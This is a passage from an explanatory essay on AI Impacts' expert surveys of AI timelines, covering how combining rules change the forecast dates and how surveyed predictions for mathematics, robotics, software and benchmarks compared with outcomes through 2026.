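### One published date or two

AI Impacts averages the two formats but publishes HLMI and FAOL separately. Adamczewski argues for merging these too, saying that they are two framings of one question and that readers will remember only one headline number. Separate results let readers pick the one that suits their preconceptions.

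Adamczewski checked how the 2023 results were reported in the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, and the authors may have had reasons for choosing HLMI other than preferring its date. HLMI comes first in the paper, more than twice as many people answered the question, and its definition sounds more like what people usually mean by human-level AI. Still, most of their readers learned that researchers expect machines to match humans by 2047, but not that answers to an equivalent question gave 2116.

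Adamczewski's merged forecast gives the two questions equal weight and reaches 50% in 2073. It uses a different method of combining answers, so this date is not a simple average of 2047 and 2116. Adamczewski advises against quoting the 50% year alone and prefers a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A range is less likely to suggest false precision, but this one covers only the uncertainty in the merged forecast, not the possibility that the answers to all the wordings share an error.

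One objection to merging is that if respondents understood HLMI and FAOL as different events, 2073 is a forecast of neither. Another is that a central figure describes few of the respondents on FAOL, since Adamczewski found that their answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. Adamczewski replies that science routinely combines things that are alike in some ways and different in others, and that anyone who objects to merging should also object to averaging the two question formats. But the two formats are ways of asking about the same curve, whereas tasks and occupations may not be the same milestone, so it is reasonable to average the formats while keeping HLMI and FAOL separate.

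AI Impacts announced Adamczewski's reanalysis on its blog in December 2024, but the journal version of the 2023 results, published in October 2025, still gives separate dates for HLMI and FAOL. Both are in the abstract, which makes the later one harder to overlook. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of*..., a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also reports both in a few lines and points out that HLMI would seem to imply FAOL. If people copy the whole sentence, printing the two dates together prevents selective quotation about as well as merging them does.

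In a footnote, Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree, but regards the point as rather philosophical. It also has a practical bearing on the spread in the merged forecast, where the middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. Some of that spread comes from people with different views, and some from people with similar views who were asked different questions. To find out how much of it is disagreement, AI Impacts would have to ask the same respondents more than one version of the question.

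## How the choice of combining method changes the forecast

A survey's headline date depends on both the answers and the rule analysts choose for combining them. The common rules differ mostly in how they treat extreme answers, and AI researchers give many extreme answers.

### Four rules applied to five answers

Suppose five researchers each say how many years it will take until a milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, and how likely it is to arrive within 30 years:

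| Researcher | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 90% |
| Ben | 20 | 70% |
| Chloe | 40 | 40% |
| Dev | 80 | 10% |
| Eva | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The mean waiting time is 2,030 years, although four of the five researchers named a date within 80 years. A waiting time can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so no early answer can offset Eva's much later one. If Eva had written a million years, the mean would have been 200,030 years.

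The median is the middle answer, 40 years, and it stays the same however large Eva's answer is. Taking the median of the years gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities. After 40 years, Chloe's curve is at exactly 50%, Ana's and Ben's are higher, and Dev's and Eva's are lower, so the median probability in the median year is 50%. The same argument works for any odd number of steadily rising curves. Adamczewski noticed this agreement in the survey data and suspected it was a theorem, but had not tried to prove it.

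AI Impacts uses the mean of the probabilities, which here is 42%. Probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%, so any one of the five people can move this mean by at most 20 percentage points. But differences between small probabilities barely affect the mean. If Eva had answered 1% instead of 0.1%, it would have risen by less than 0.2 points.

The geometric mean of odds responds much more to such differences. The analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back:

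9 × 2.33 × 0.67 × 0.11 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00156  
Fifth root ≈ 0.274, which is a probability of about 22%

The result is half the mean of the probabilities because Eva's 1 in 1,000 counts as a far stronger statement than Dev's 1 in 10. If Eva had answered one in a million, the result would have been 6%. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the product zero whatever the others answer. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, which makes the result 100%. If one person answers 0% and another 100%, the result is undefined.

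### Extreme answers in the 2023 survey

Averaging the years works just as badly on real answers. The median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but Adamczewski calculated a mean of 1,310. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. An answer of "never" counted as 100 million years, so four such answers among the 875 people who answered in this format would be enough to produce the 457,000-year mean.

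The geometric mean of odds also fails, because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and in almost any year many of the fitted curves are so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. The rounding is also biased towards 1, because computers store numbers near 0 more precisely than numbers near 1. A very high probability therefore becomes exactly 1 before an equally extreme low one becomes exactly 0.

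An analyst can still use the geometric mean of odds by winsorizing the answers, that is, replacing every answer beyond some limit with that limit, but the result then depends on the limits chosen. For the five researchers, limits of 0.1% and 99.9% give 22%, limits of 1% and 99% give 30%, and limits of 10% and 90% give 41%. Adamczewski found that, for the real HLMI and FAOL answers, the mean of the probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with limits of 10% and 90%. Adamczewski considers these limits very tight, since the survey asked for dates at those probabilities.

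Extreme answers deserve more weight when the people who give them know more than the rest. Reeves and Pennock, in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, compared ways of combining forecasts from an online contest in which thousands of people gave probabilities for American football games. The mean of the probabilities beat the geometric mean and every average of the odds, except when they included only forecasters identified in advance as the best. Most people's extreme answers were apparently overconfident. AI researchers get far less feedback on long-range forecasts than football fans get on games, so their extreme answers probably deserve no more trust than the fans' answers.

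### Adamczewski's reanalysis

The merged forecast by Adamczewski uses medians, unlike the original forecasts for HLMI and FAOL:

| Answers | Rule | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL merged | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI | Mean of probabilities (original) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean of probabilities (original) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The 50% date for FAOL in this table is six years earlier than the 2116 date Grace and colleagues published, but the difference has little effect on the comparison.

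The merged forecast differs from the original HLMI forecast in two main ways, which affect different parts of the curve. Its 50% date is 2073 instead of 2047, almost entirely because merging adds the answers about occupations. When Adamczewski kept HLMI and FAOL apart, the new settings gave 50% dates very similar to the original ones.

The earlier 80% date comes from using the median. If Adamczewski had merged the two groups but kept the mean of the probabilities, the merged curve would have been halfway between the original two. In 2110 those are at 80% and 50%, so the merged curve would have been at 65% and reached 80% only after 2110. With medians, it reaches 80% by 2103.

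The median gave a steeper curve than the mean on all six milestones that Adamczewski plotted, starting lower and ending higher. To see why, suppose the five researchers' curves are at 50%, 20%, 5%, 1% and 0% after 10 years, and at 100%, 99%, 90%, 60% and 1% after 100 years. The mean rises from 15% to 70%, while the median rises from 5% to 90%. Ana's early confidence raises the mean at 10 years and Eva's lasting doubt lowers it at 100 years, but neither affects the median.

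This also explains the strange date of 2843. A majority of respondents are nearly certain of full automation by 2500, but a large minority still give it a low probability, which keeps the mean probability low for centuries. A reader who thinks this minority might be right has a reason to prefer the mean, because it lets their doubt affect the forecast. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same result whether it is applied to years or probabilities, and had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

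### Fitted curves and confidence bands

Adamczewski also replaced the gamma curves with curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points, and with several other standard families, and the combined forecast hardly changed. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points, and in at least 15% of cases the fit was very poor. One respondent gave HLMI or another milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted probability was 99.98%.

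Adamczewski did not fully understand why, except that most of the gamma fits were acceptable. Much of the reason is that errors in individual curves have little effect on the combined forecast. The respondent's curve is off by 10 percentage points, which shifts the mean of 1,714 curves by 0.006 points. Even if 15% of the curves were 10 points too high, the mean would rise by only 1.5 points. The median is usually even less sensitive, because moving a curve from 90% to 99.98% doesn't change the median if it is below 90%.

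The confidence band in the original plots can make respondents seem to agree more than they do. To draw it, the analysts repeatedly took random samples from the respondents, calculated each sample's mean curve, and kept the middle 95% of the results. The band therefore measures sampling error, not the spread of opinion. If half of 1,714 people gave a milestone a 0% chance by some year and the other half gave it 100%, the mean would be 50% and the 95% band would run only from about 48% to 52%.

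Opinions about FAOL by 2080 fit this pattern fairly closely. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot, so Adamczewski shows only the middle half of them. For the merged forecast in 2103, the median is 80% and the middle half runs from 25% to 100%.

### Bias, information and noise

Means and medians both give a central value of the answers. To find out which errors such rules can correct, *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides the causes of forecasting error into bias, lack of information and noise. In the paper's example, someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should answer 25%. One who sees the first toss answers 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation reflects information. One who wrongly believes that the coin lands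 heads 60% of the time answers 36%, which is bias. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first also answers 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise because the unrelated toss doesn't affect the outcome.

They applied the model to geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. For ordinary participants 30 days before the outcome, they estimated that removing all noise would cut the Brier score by about half. Removing bias would cut it by about a quarter, as would supplying the missing information.

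*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) then used the same tournaments to test combining rules. Averaging improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Among participants without training, taking the mean of the probabilities lowered the Brier score by about 0.07 through noise reduction, but raised it by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information. It added bias because the mean tends to be too close to 50%, and it lost information because it treats all disagreement as noise, even when people disagree because they know different things.

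The researchers recommend converting probabilities to probits, a scale with no upper or lower limit, before averaging them. This removed most of the added bias. Like odds, probits don't work for answers of 0% or 100%, so the researchers replaced those answers with 1% and 99%. An analyst of the AI surveys would have to make a similar choice for many more answers.

The comparison covers forecasts made up to 60 days ahead, so it can only suggest what happens over decades. At the longer horizons, the methods that could correct bias or merge knowledge gained more from correcting bias than from merging knowledge. Satopää and colleagues suspect that this is because people are "roughly equally ignorant about far-off futures". If so, a survey about HLMI contains little private knowledge for a better combining method to extract, and correcting bias is more promising.

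Measuring bias with this model requires known outcomes for many questions. The tournament comparisons used between 87 and 191 resolved questions. Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias for a single event "difficult, arguably impossible". The 39 narrower tasks in the 2023 survey would be too few to measure bias this way, even if all the forecast dates had passed.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

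An analyst can also correct the pull toward 50% after averaging. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, transform the combined probability p with

t(p) = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

This is known as extremizing. With a = 2.5, a combined forecast of 70% becomes 89%, while 50% stays where it is.

The first reason the average forecast can be too close to 50% is noise near the ends of the scale. If the evidence justifies 99%, a careless forecaster can be only one point too high but many points too low, so errors pull the mean down. The second reason is that each forecaster lacks information that others have. Suppose three people start at 50% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 60%. Each is right to answer 60%, but someone who had all three pieces should answer 77%. If all three had found the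 same piece of evidence, 60% would be correct.

Baron and colleagues tested this on 80 two-option questions from the first year of a geopolitical tournament, after dividing the forecasters on each question by how expert they considered themselves:

| Forecasters | Best value of a for the mean | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
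| Others | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |

The less expert group's forecasts needed more extremizing and ended up scoring slightly better. But the researchers chose each value of a using the same questions on which they scored it, so the gains are probably somewhat exaggerated. They also mention other data in which the best value was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also raises the concern that the analyst is free to choose how much to extremize.

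The AI surveys provide no outcomes from which to estimate a for HLMI, and researchers who read the same papers are closer to the case in which everyone has found the same evidence. Extremizing also can't correct a date that is too early or too late, because it leaves the 50% date unchanged and only makes the forecast look more certain. With a = 2.5, the original HLMI curve would still reach 50% in 2047, but the chance by 2031 would fall from 20% to 3% and the chance by 2110 would rise from 80% to 97%.

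*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* points out that the push should be away from a prior probability, the one people would give before seeing their own evidence, which need not be 50%. If the prior chance of HLMI by 2047 was 20%, multiplying the combined forecast's distance from it (in log odds) by 2.5 raises the forecast from 50% to 89%. If the prior was 80%, the same step lowers the forecast to 11%. AI Impacts does not ask respondents for a prior.

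### Averaging a few top performers

When some forecasters are reliably better than others, the simplest way to improve the average is to leave out the weaker ones. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick) ranks people by past accuracy and averages the forecasts of the top three to six. A group this small keeps most of the benefit of averaging while excluding the worst forecasters.

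In about 31,700 estimates from laboratory experiments and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists between 1969 and 2009, small groups almost always beat the person with the best record and often beat the whole crowd. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that the combined forecast of the ten economists with the best records over the previous five quarters was more accurate than the full panel's. One person's top ranking can be short-lived. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in the second half of 2005, but ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation in the next six months.

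Choosing the wrong people would add fairly little error. In the illustrative group of 1,714, whose average typically misses by 22.3 years, the average of five members picked at random would miss by 24.9. But the potential gain from choosing the right people depends on records of past accuracy, which AI Impacts does not have. It asks respondents about their experience and how much thought they have given the subject, but neither shows whether their earlier forecasts were accurate. Mannes and colleagues warn that people often mistake confidence, talkativeness or the amount of information someone has for expertise. Averaging a small group also does not remove any bias its members share with everyone else.

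### Asking people to predict other people's answers

Two methods can find better-informed respondents without any record of past forecasts. They require one additional question, about what the other respondents will answer.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than respondents predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no also expected most people to say yes, because they understood the mistake. "No" therefore received more votes than predicted, so the method selects it.

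The method assumes that respondents know roughly how people would vote if each answer were true, but not which answer is true. Suppose 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it were not. Respondents' predictions of the "yes" vote will then average between 60% and 90%. If 60% actually say yes, that is less than predicted, so "no" is correct even though most respondents said yes.

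Over 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. In the general-knowledge study, people mostly predicted that others would split fairly evenly, so the method had little chance to overturn the majority. Similarly, the economist Aurelien Baillon says in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* that the method returns the majority's answer if respondents have no idea what others think and guess 50%.

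Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, use the same extra question for numerical estimates. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, describes the simplest version of their method, the minimal pivot:

Corrected estimate = 2 × mean answer − mean prediction of others' answers

Suppose a milestone is 40 years away, but the evidence all researchers share points to 20 years. Half of them also have private evidence that points to 40 on average. They weight the shared and private evidence equally and answer 30 on average, while the rest answer 20, so the mean answer is 25. When asked to predict their colleagues' answers, the researchers without private evidence predict 20. Those with private evidence know that many colleagues lack it, and predict 22.5 on average. The mean prediction is 21.25.

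The mean answer is 3.75 years above the mean prediction, which shows that private evidence points to a later date. The minimal pivot adds this gap to the mean answer once, giving 28.75 years. Rilling's neutral pivot adds it twice, giving 32.5. An analyst who knew how many people had private evidence, and how much weight they gave it, would add the gap four times and get exactly 40. Rilling shows that an analyst can add the gap at most twice without risking a larger expected squared error than the mean answer's in some large crowd of this kind.

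The neutral pivot beat the mean in all twelve data sets that Rilling examined and was the best of seven methods in eight. On calorie estimates, it reduced the typical error from 419 to 382. The only data sets about future events were predictions of college basketball games, where the typical error fell by just 1% to 3%. This suggests that the method helps less with forecasts than with questions whose answers some people already know.

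These methods need respondents to predict the answers given in the same survey. AI Impacts came close to collecting such predictions in 2023, when it asked respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher, but it did not ask what date they thought that researcher would give. The expert panel's question about votes in 2030 does not provide these predictions either, because it asks how people will vote years from now.

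A question asking respondents what dates they expect others to give is missing but would be easy to add. A gap between those dates and respondents' own could reveal private evidence that the average underweights, but it would not reveal a mistake that everyone makes. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

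## How the surveyed predictions turned out

Only outcomes can show whether the answers were right, however they are combined. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) have not arrived, but AI has now done many of the narrower tasks in the AI Impacts surveys.

### The 2016 forecasts after six and a half years

Levermore (2023) checked the 32 tasks from the 2016 survey about six and a half years after the researchers made their forecasts. AI Impacts had told respondents to count a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of choosing to. Levermore therefore asked which tasks should have been feasible after 5.5 years, and gave the labs another year to do them in public. Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the fixed-years questions all covered periods of at least ten years.

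By Levermore's judgement, AI had done ten of the 32 tasks. It could group unfamiliar images, show a filmed scene from a new angle, transcribe speech, sort long lists, write simple Python code, answer three kinds of factual question, explain its moves in a game and play poker at championship level. The researchers' median probabilities implied about nine successes. Levermore then calculated a Brier score for the real forecasts and for several altered versions:

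| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 (0.26 in Levermore's summary) |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

Levermore concludes that the researchers were "in general pretty accurate", and that they were right about the overall pace and slightly accurate about which areas would move fastest. The evidence is weaker for areas than for pace, because someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each a 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers.

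Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the question, so a task with a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10 counted as 10%. Under this rule, eight tasks had a chance of at least 50%, and AI had done four of them. The other 24 had a chance of 10% or less, and AI had done six. AI had done a larger share of the tasks that researchers thought more likely, but eight tasks chosen at random would include at least four of the ten successes nearly one time in five.

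The score of 0.31 for shuffled dates makes the researchers' ordering look better than it was, because Levermore shuffled the dates only once. With the same rounding, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Rounding makes the scores for shifted dates change abruptly. For example, the researchers gave AI an even chance of answering simple factual questions within 5 years. Shifting that to 6 years moves it past the cutoff, so the rounded forecast drops from 50% to 10%.

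Levermore calls the judgements about which tasks AI had done "a little subjective" and gives a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the true number. Labs may have done some tasks without telling anyone, which would make the count of ten too low. In February 2023, Levermore decided that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks and pass plagiarism detectors, but another grader decided a few months later that it could. Counting the essay as a success would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.24, as much as shortening every wait by a factor of 1.2 would.

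### The same questions in 2022

That other grader was the writer Scott Alexander, whose *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023) compared the 2016 forecasts with the year in which AI first did each task. He found that six tasks came earlier than the median forecast and six came later. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, and it had not.

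AI Impacts repeated the questions between 12 June and 3 August 2022, and these forecasts did much worse. Alexander found that nine tasks had come earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and none on time or late. The median forecasts for six of them were:

| Task | Year AI first did it, by Alexander's grading | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
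| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions | 2022 | 2021 | 2026–27 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

AI had done the first three before AI Impacts asked about them. The poker program Pluribus beat professionals, including a World Series champion, in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this to take another five years. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so read the question as harder than it was. Alexander tests this explanation using ChatGPT, which appeared a few months after the survey closed. Three judges decided that it could do five tasks no earlier system had managed. Respondents had no such reason to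 misread the questions about those tasks in the summer of 2022, yet their median forecasts were between four and ten years.

Nine tasks were achieved early and none late, but no task could have been late by June 2023, because the earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024. Eight of the nine were achieved before the date by which respondents had given them even a 10% chance, which is stronger evidence that progress was faster than forecast.

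Some of the gap may also come from lenient grading. AI Impacts' wording for the factual questions required a system to find answers online and answer "any" of the questions better than an expert with internet access. The first version of ChatGPT could not search the web. A respondent who took the wording literally had reason to name a later year. Lenient grading does not explain the gap for poker, where all three judges agreed.

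Alexander also compared the order in which respondents expected AI to do the tasks with the actual order, and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method. In both 2016 and 2022, respondents expected Angry Birds to be among the first tasks AI would master, but AI still had not mastered the game when Alexander wrote.

### Naming a constant distance

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents pick a number of years to convey an attitude rather than working out a date. "Six years" might mean that a problem is hard but not hopeless and that the people working on it deserve support, whether the respondent says it in 2016 or 2022. If AI solves the problem in 2023, the people who said six years in 2016 look prescient and those who said it in 2022 look foolish. Alexander compares this to Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, according to which people always predict that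 transformative AI is about 30 years away.

The median forecast date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. This is halfway between no change, as expected if respondents had settled expectations and learned nothing new, and a six-year shift, as expected if they always predicted the same number of years until each task was achieved. The mean moved only about one year later, because the dates for publishable theorems, the Putnam mathematics competition and a bestselling novel moved earlier by 29, 24 and 14 years. Grace and colleagues report a similar drift across 18 of the tasks, 15 of which had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

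But forecasters can have a good reason to push a date back. Someone who expected laundry-folding robots in 2021 and saw none by 2022 had to name a later year. In Alexander's figures, nine tasks had a 2016 forecast of 2022 or earlier, and their dates slipped by a median of five and a half years. The median slip for the other 23 tasks was one year. Much of the three-year slip therefore comes from tasks whose dates had already arrived. Some of these tasks were in fact delayed, but AI could already do others, such as poker, by the forecast date, and the respondents had apparently not noticed.

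For eight of the 23 tasks, respondents said 10 years in 2016 and 5 years in 2022, so the predicted date moved only from 2026 to 2027. If they had simply kept the date a constant number of years away, they would have said 10 again. Their preference for round numbers is clearer. In 2022, the median answer was exactly 5 years for 16 of the 32 tasks and exactly 10 years for another six. This helps explain the low correlation, since forecasts that give half the tasks the same date contain little information about which will come first.

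The next survey fits the constant-distance account poorly. AI Impacts ran it about 14 months after the 2022 round, so if respondents had kept naming the same distances, the predicted dates would have moved a little over a year later. According to Grace and colleagues, the dates instead moved one year earlier on average. Respondents can evidently revise how many years away they expect a milestone to be when progress is as visible as it was in the year of ChatGPT. The habit of naming a standard distance probably affects answers more in years when progress is less visible, and on tasks that a respondent doesn't follow closely.

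### Skill or luck in 2016

If researchers tend to predict that moderately hard tasks are five to ten years away, they will be right whenever AI happens to do a batch of such tasks five to ten years later. The 2016 forecasts may have been right by this kind of luck. By Alexander's grading, AI had done only five of Levermore's ten tasks before ChatGPT. ChatGPT did the other five when it came out, about three months before Levermore's count. If OpenAI had released it a year later, Levermore would have found five successes when the forecasts implied nine, and would presumably have called the researchers too optimistic.

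Several of the successes also came from a single development, the improvement of large language models. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing and coding, and slower than forecast in games and robotics. These errors partly cancelled, and the total was right.

The 2016 forecasts show some evidence of skill. The researchers gave four of the 32 tasks less than a 10% chance of being done by early 2022, and AI had done none of the four when Levermore checked. They also named the right year for poker. But when similar researchers answered the same questions in 2022, their forecasts failed within a year. The two groups were mostly different people, since only about 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016, but nothing suggests that the field had become less competent in between. The 2016 forecasts were more likely precise because of lucky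 timing.

### Mathematics, which came early

The mathematical tasks had the latest predicted dates, so in 2023 nobody could say much about the accuracy of those predictions. They now have the largest errors on the list.

AI Impacts asked about three mathematical tasks. One was to do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Another was to come up with and prove, "routinely and autonomously", theorems that top journals would publish. In 2023 it added a third, which was to solve a problem from a given list of famous open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000.

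The combined curves are of the same kind as for HLMI, and the medians come from the fixed-probabilities question.

| Task | 2016, combined curve | 2016, median | 2022, median | 2023, combined curve | Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | 2025 |
| Prove and devise publishable theorems | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | 2026, for the proofs |
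| Solve a famous open problem | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | 2026 |

AI was weak at mathematics when the 2023 respondents answered. Grace and colleagues note that AI still trailed humans in competition-level mathematics according to an April 2024 report, and that three months later Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90. AFP reported in July 2026 that two Chinese companies had perfect scores on that year's Olympiad (*AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*).

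Solutions to the open problems followed within months. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. The solution shows that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) describes the proof, which consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.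 The Lean community certified it on 21 November.

How well these results match AI Impacts' wording depends on how much people contributed. Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis until near the end, so that proof does not clearly count as solving a problem without more human input. The Navier–Stokes proof comes closer, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the proof's method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A less disputed case is the counterexample Anthropic posted on 2 December, which settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's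 researchers then confirmed it.

The 2023 respondents' combined forecast was that AI would take 27 years to solve an open problem, but it took about three. The error is slightly larger under AI Impacts' definition of feasibility, which counts a task that a lab completes in September 2026 as already feasible in the autumn of 2025. The theorem task is harder to judge because it also requires AI to think of theorems worth proving. AI has clearly proved results good enough for any leading journal, but people chose the famous questions it worked on.

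These dates were for a 50% chance, but the 2016 respondents also gave dates for a 10% chance. For the Putnam competition, the median date for a 10% chance was 2031, six years after AI passed the test. For publishable theorems it was 2026, so the median respondent gave roughly a 10% chance to what has happened since the survey.

In mathematics, too, the 2022 forecasts turned out better than the 2016 ones, although in 2023 the older forecasts had looked good and the newer ones bad. The 2022 median for the Putnam competition was only two years too late, compared with 26 years for the 2016 median, and the 2022 date for theorems was also much closer. Researchers had learned something about mathematics between the two surveys, even as they overlooked what AI could already do elsewhere. They learned little more over the following year. In the fixed-probabilities answers, the average wait for publishable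 theorems, excluding extreme answers, was practically the same in 2023 as in 2022, though the margin of error was about seven years either way.

### Physical tasks, which came late

Robots did worse than the researchers expected. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a combined 2016 forecast that gave an even chance that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee by about 2022. Levermore and Alexander both judged in 2023 that no robot could. The forecast also gave an even chance that a robot with ordinary hardware would assemble any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions by 2024, but none could by the end of that year. The date for a third physical task, beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets with a two-legged robot, was 2028, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

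In 2023, AI Impacts also asked when a machine would install the electrical wiring in a new house after a one-sentence instruction. Grace and colleagues give a combined forecast of 17 years, or 2040. Respondents thus expected machines to wire a house five years before they proved publishable theorems and ten years before they solved a famous open problem in mathematics, but the mathematics came first.

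The forecast order held within mathematics, where respondents put the Putnam competition before the research tasks, but it failed between different kinds of work. The 2023 respondents also wrongly expected a 20-year gap between a bestselling novel and research mathematics. However one judges AI's novels, the gap was at most about three years, because AI solved the open problems in 2026.

In software, as in mathematics, AI has progressed faster than forecast. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a website that takes payments from scratch by 2028. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes a far larger job, in which Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into Rust in 11 days.

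No single correction would fix forecasts like these. Multiplying every predicted wait in the 2016 survey by the same factor would improve the dates for either mathematical or robotic tasks and worsen the dates for the other. Correcting each area separately would require knowing in advance which areas of AI were about to speed up, which the researchers did not know.

### Forecasts for a single year

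People have done better with shorter and more exact questions. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited readers to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results:

| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
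| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

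The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Those for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld were off by 7 and 13 points in opposite directions, and the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. The FrontierMath forecast was a little easier than it looks, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. About two thirds of the forecasters on the final leaderboard answered after the announcement.

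Epoch AI suggests two causes for the Cybench error, based on the written reasons of a few dozen participants. Some forecasters said that the test was hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected labs to hide high scores, since a model that wins hacking contests would attract scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error, because many participants expected revenue to double or triple and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

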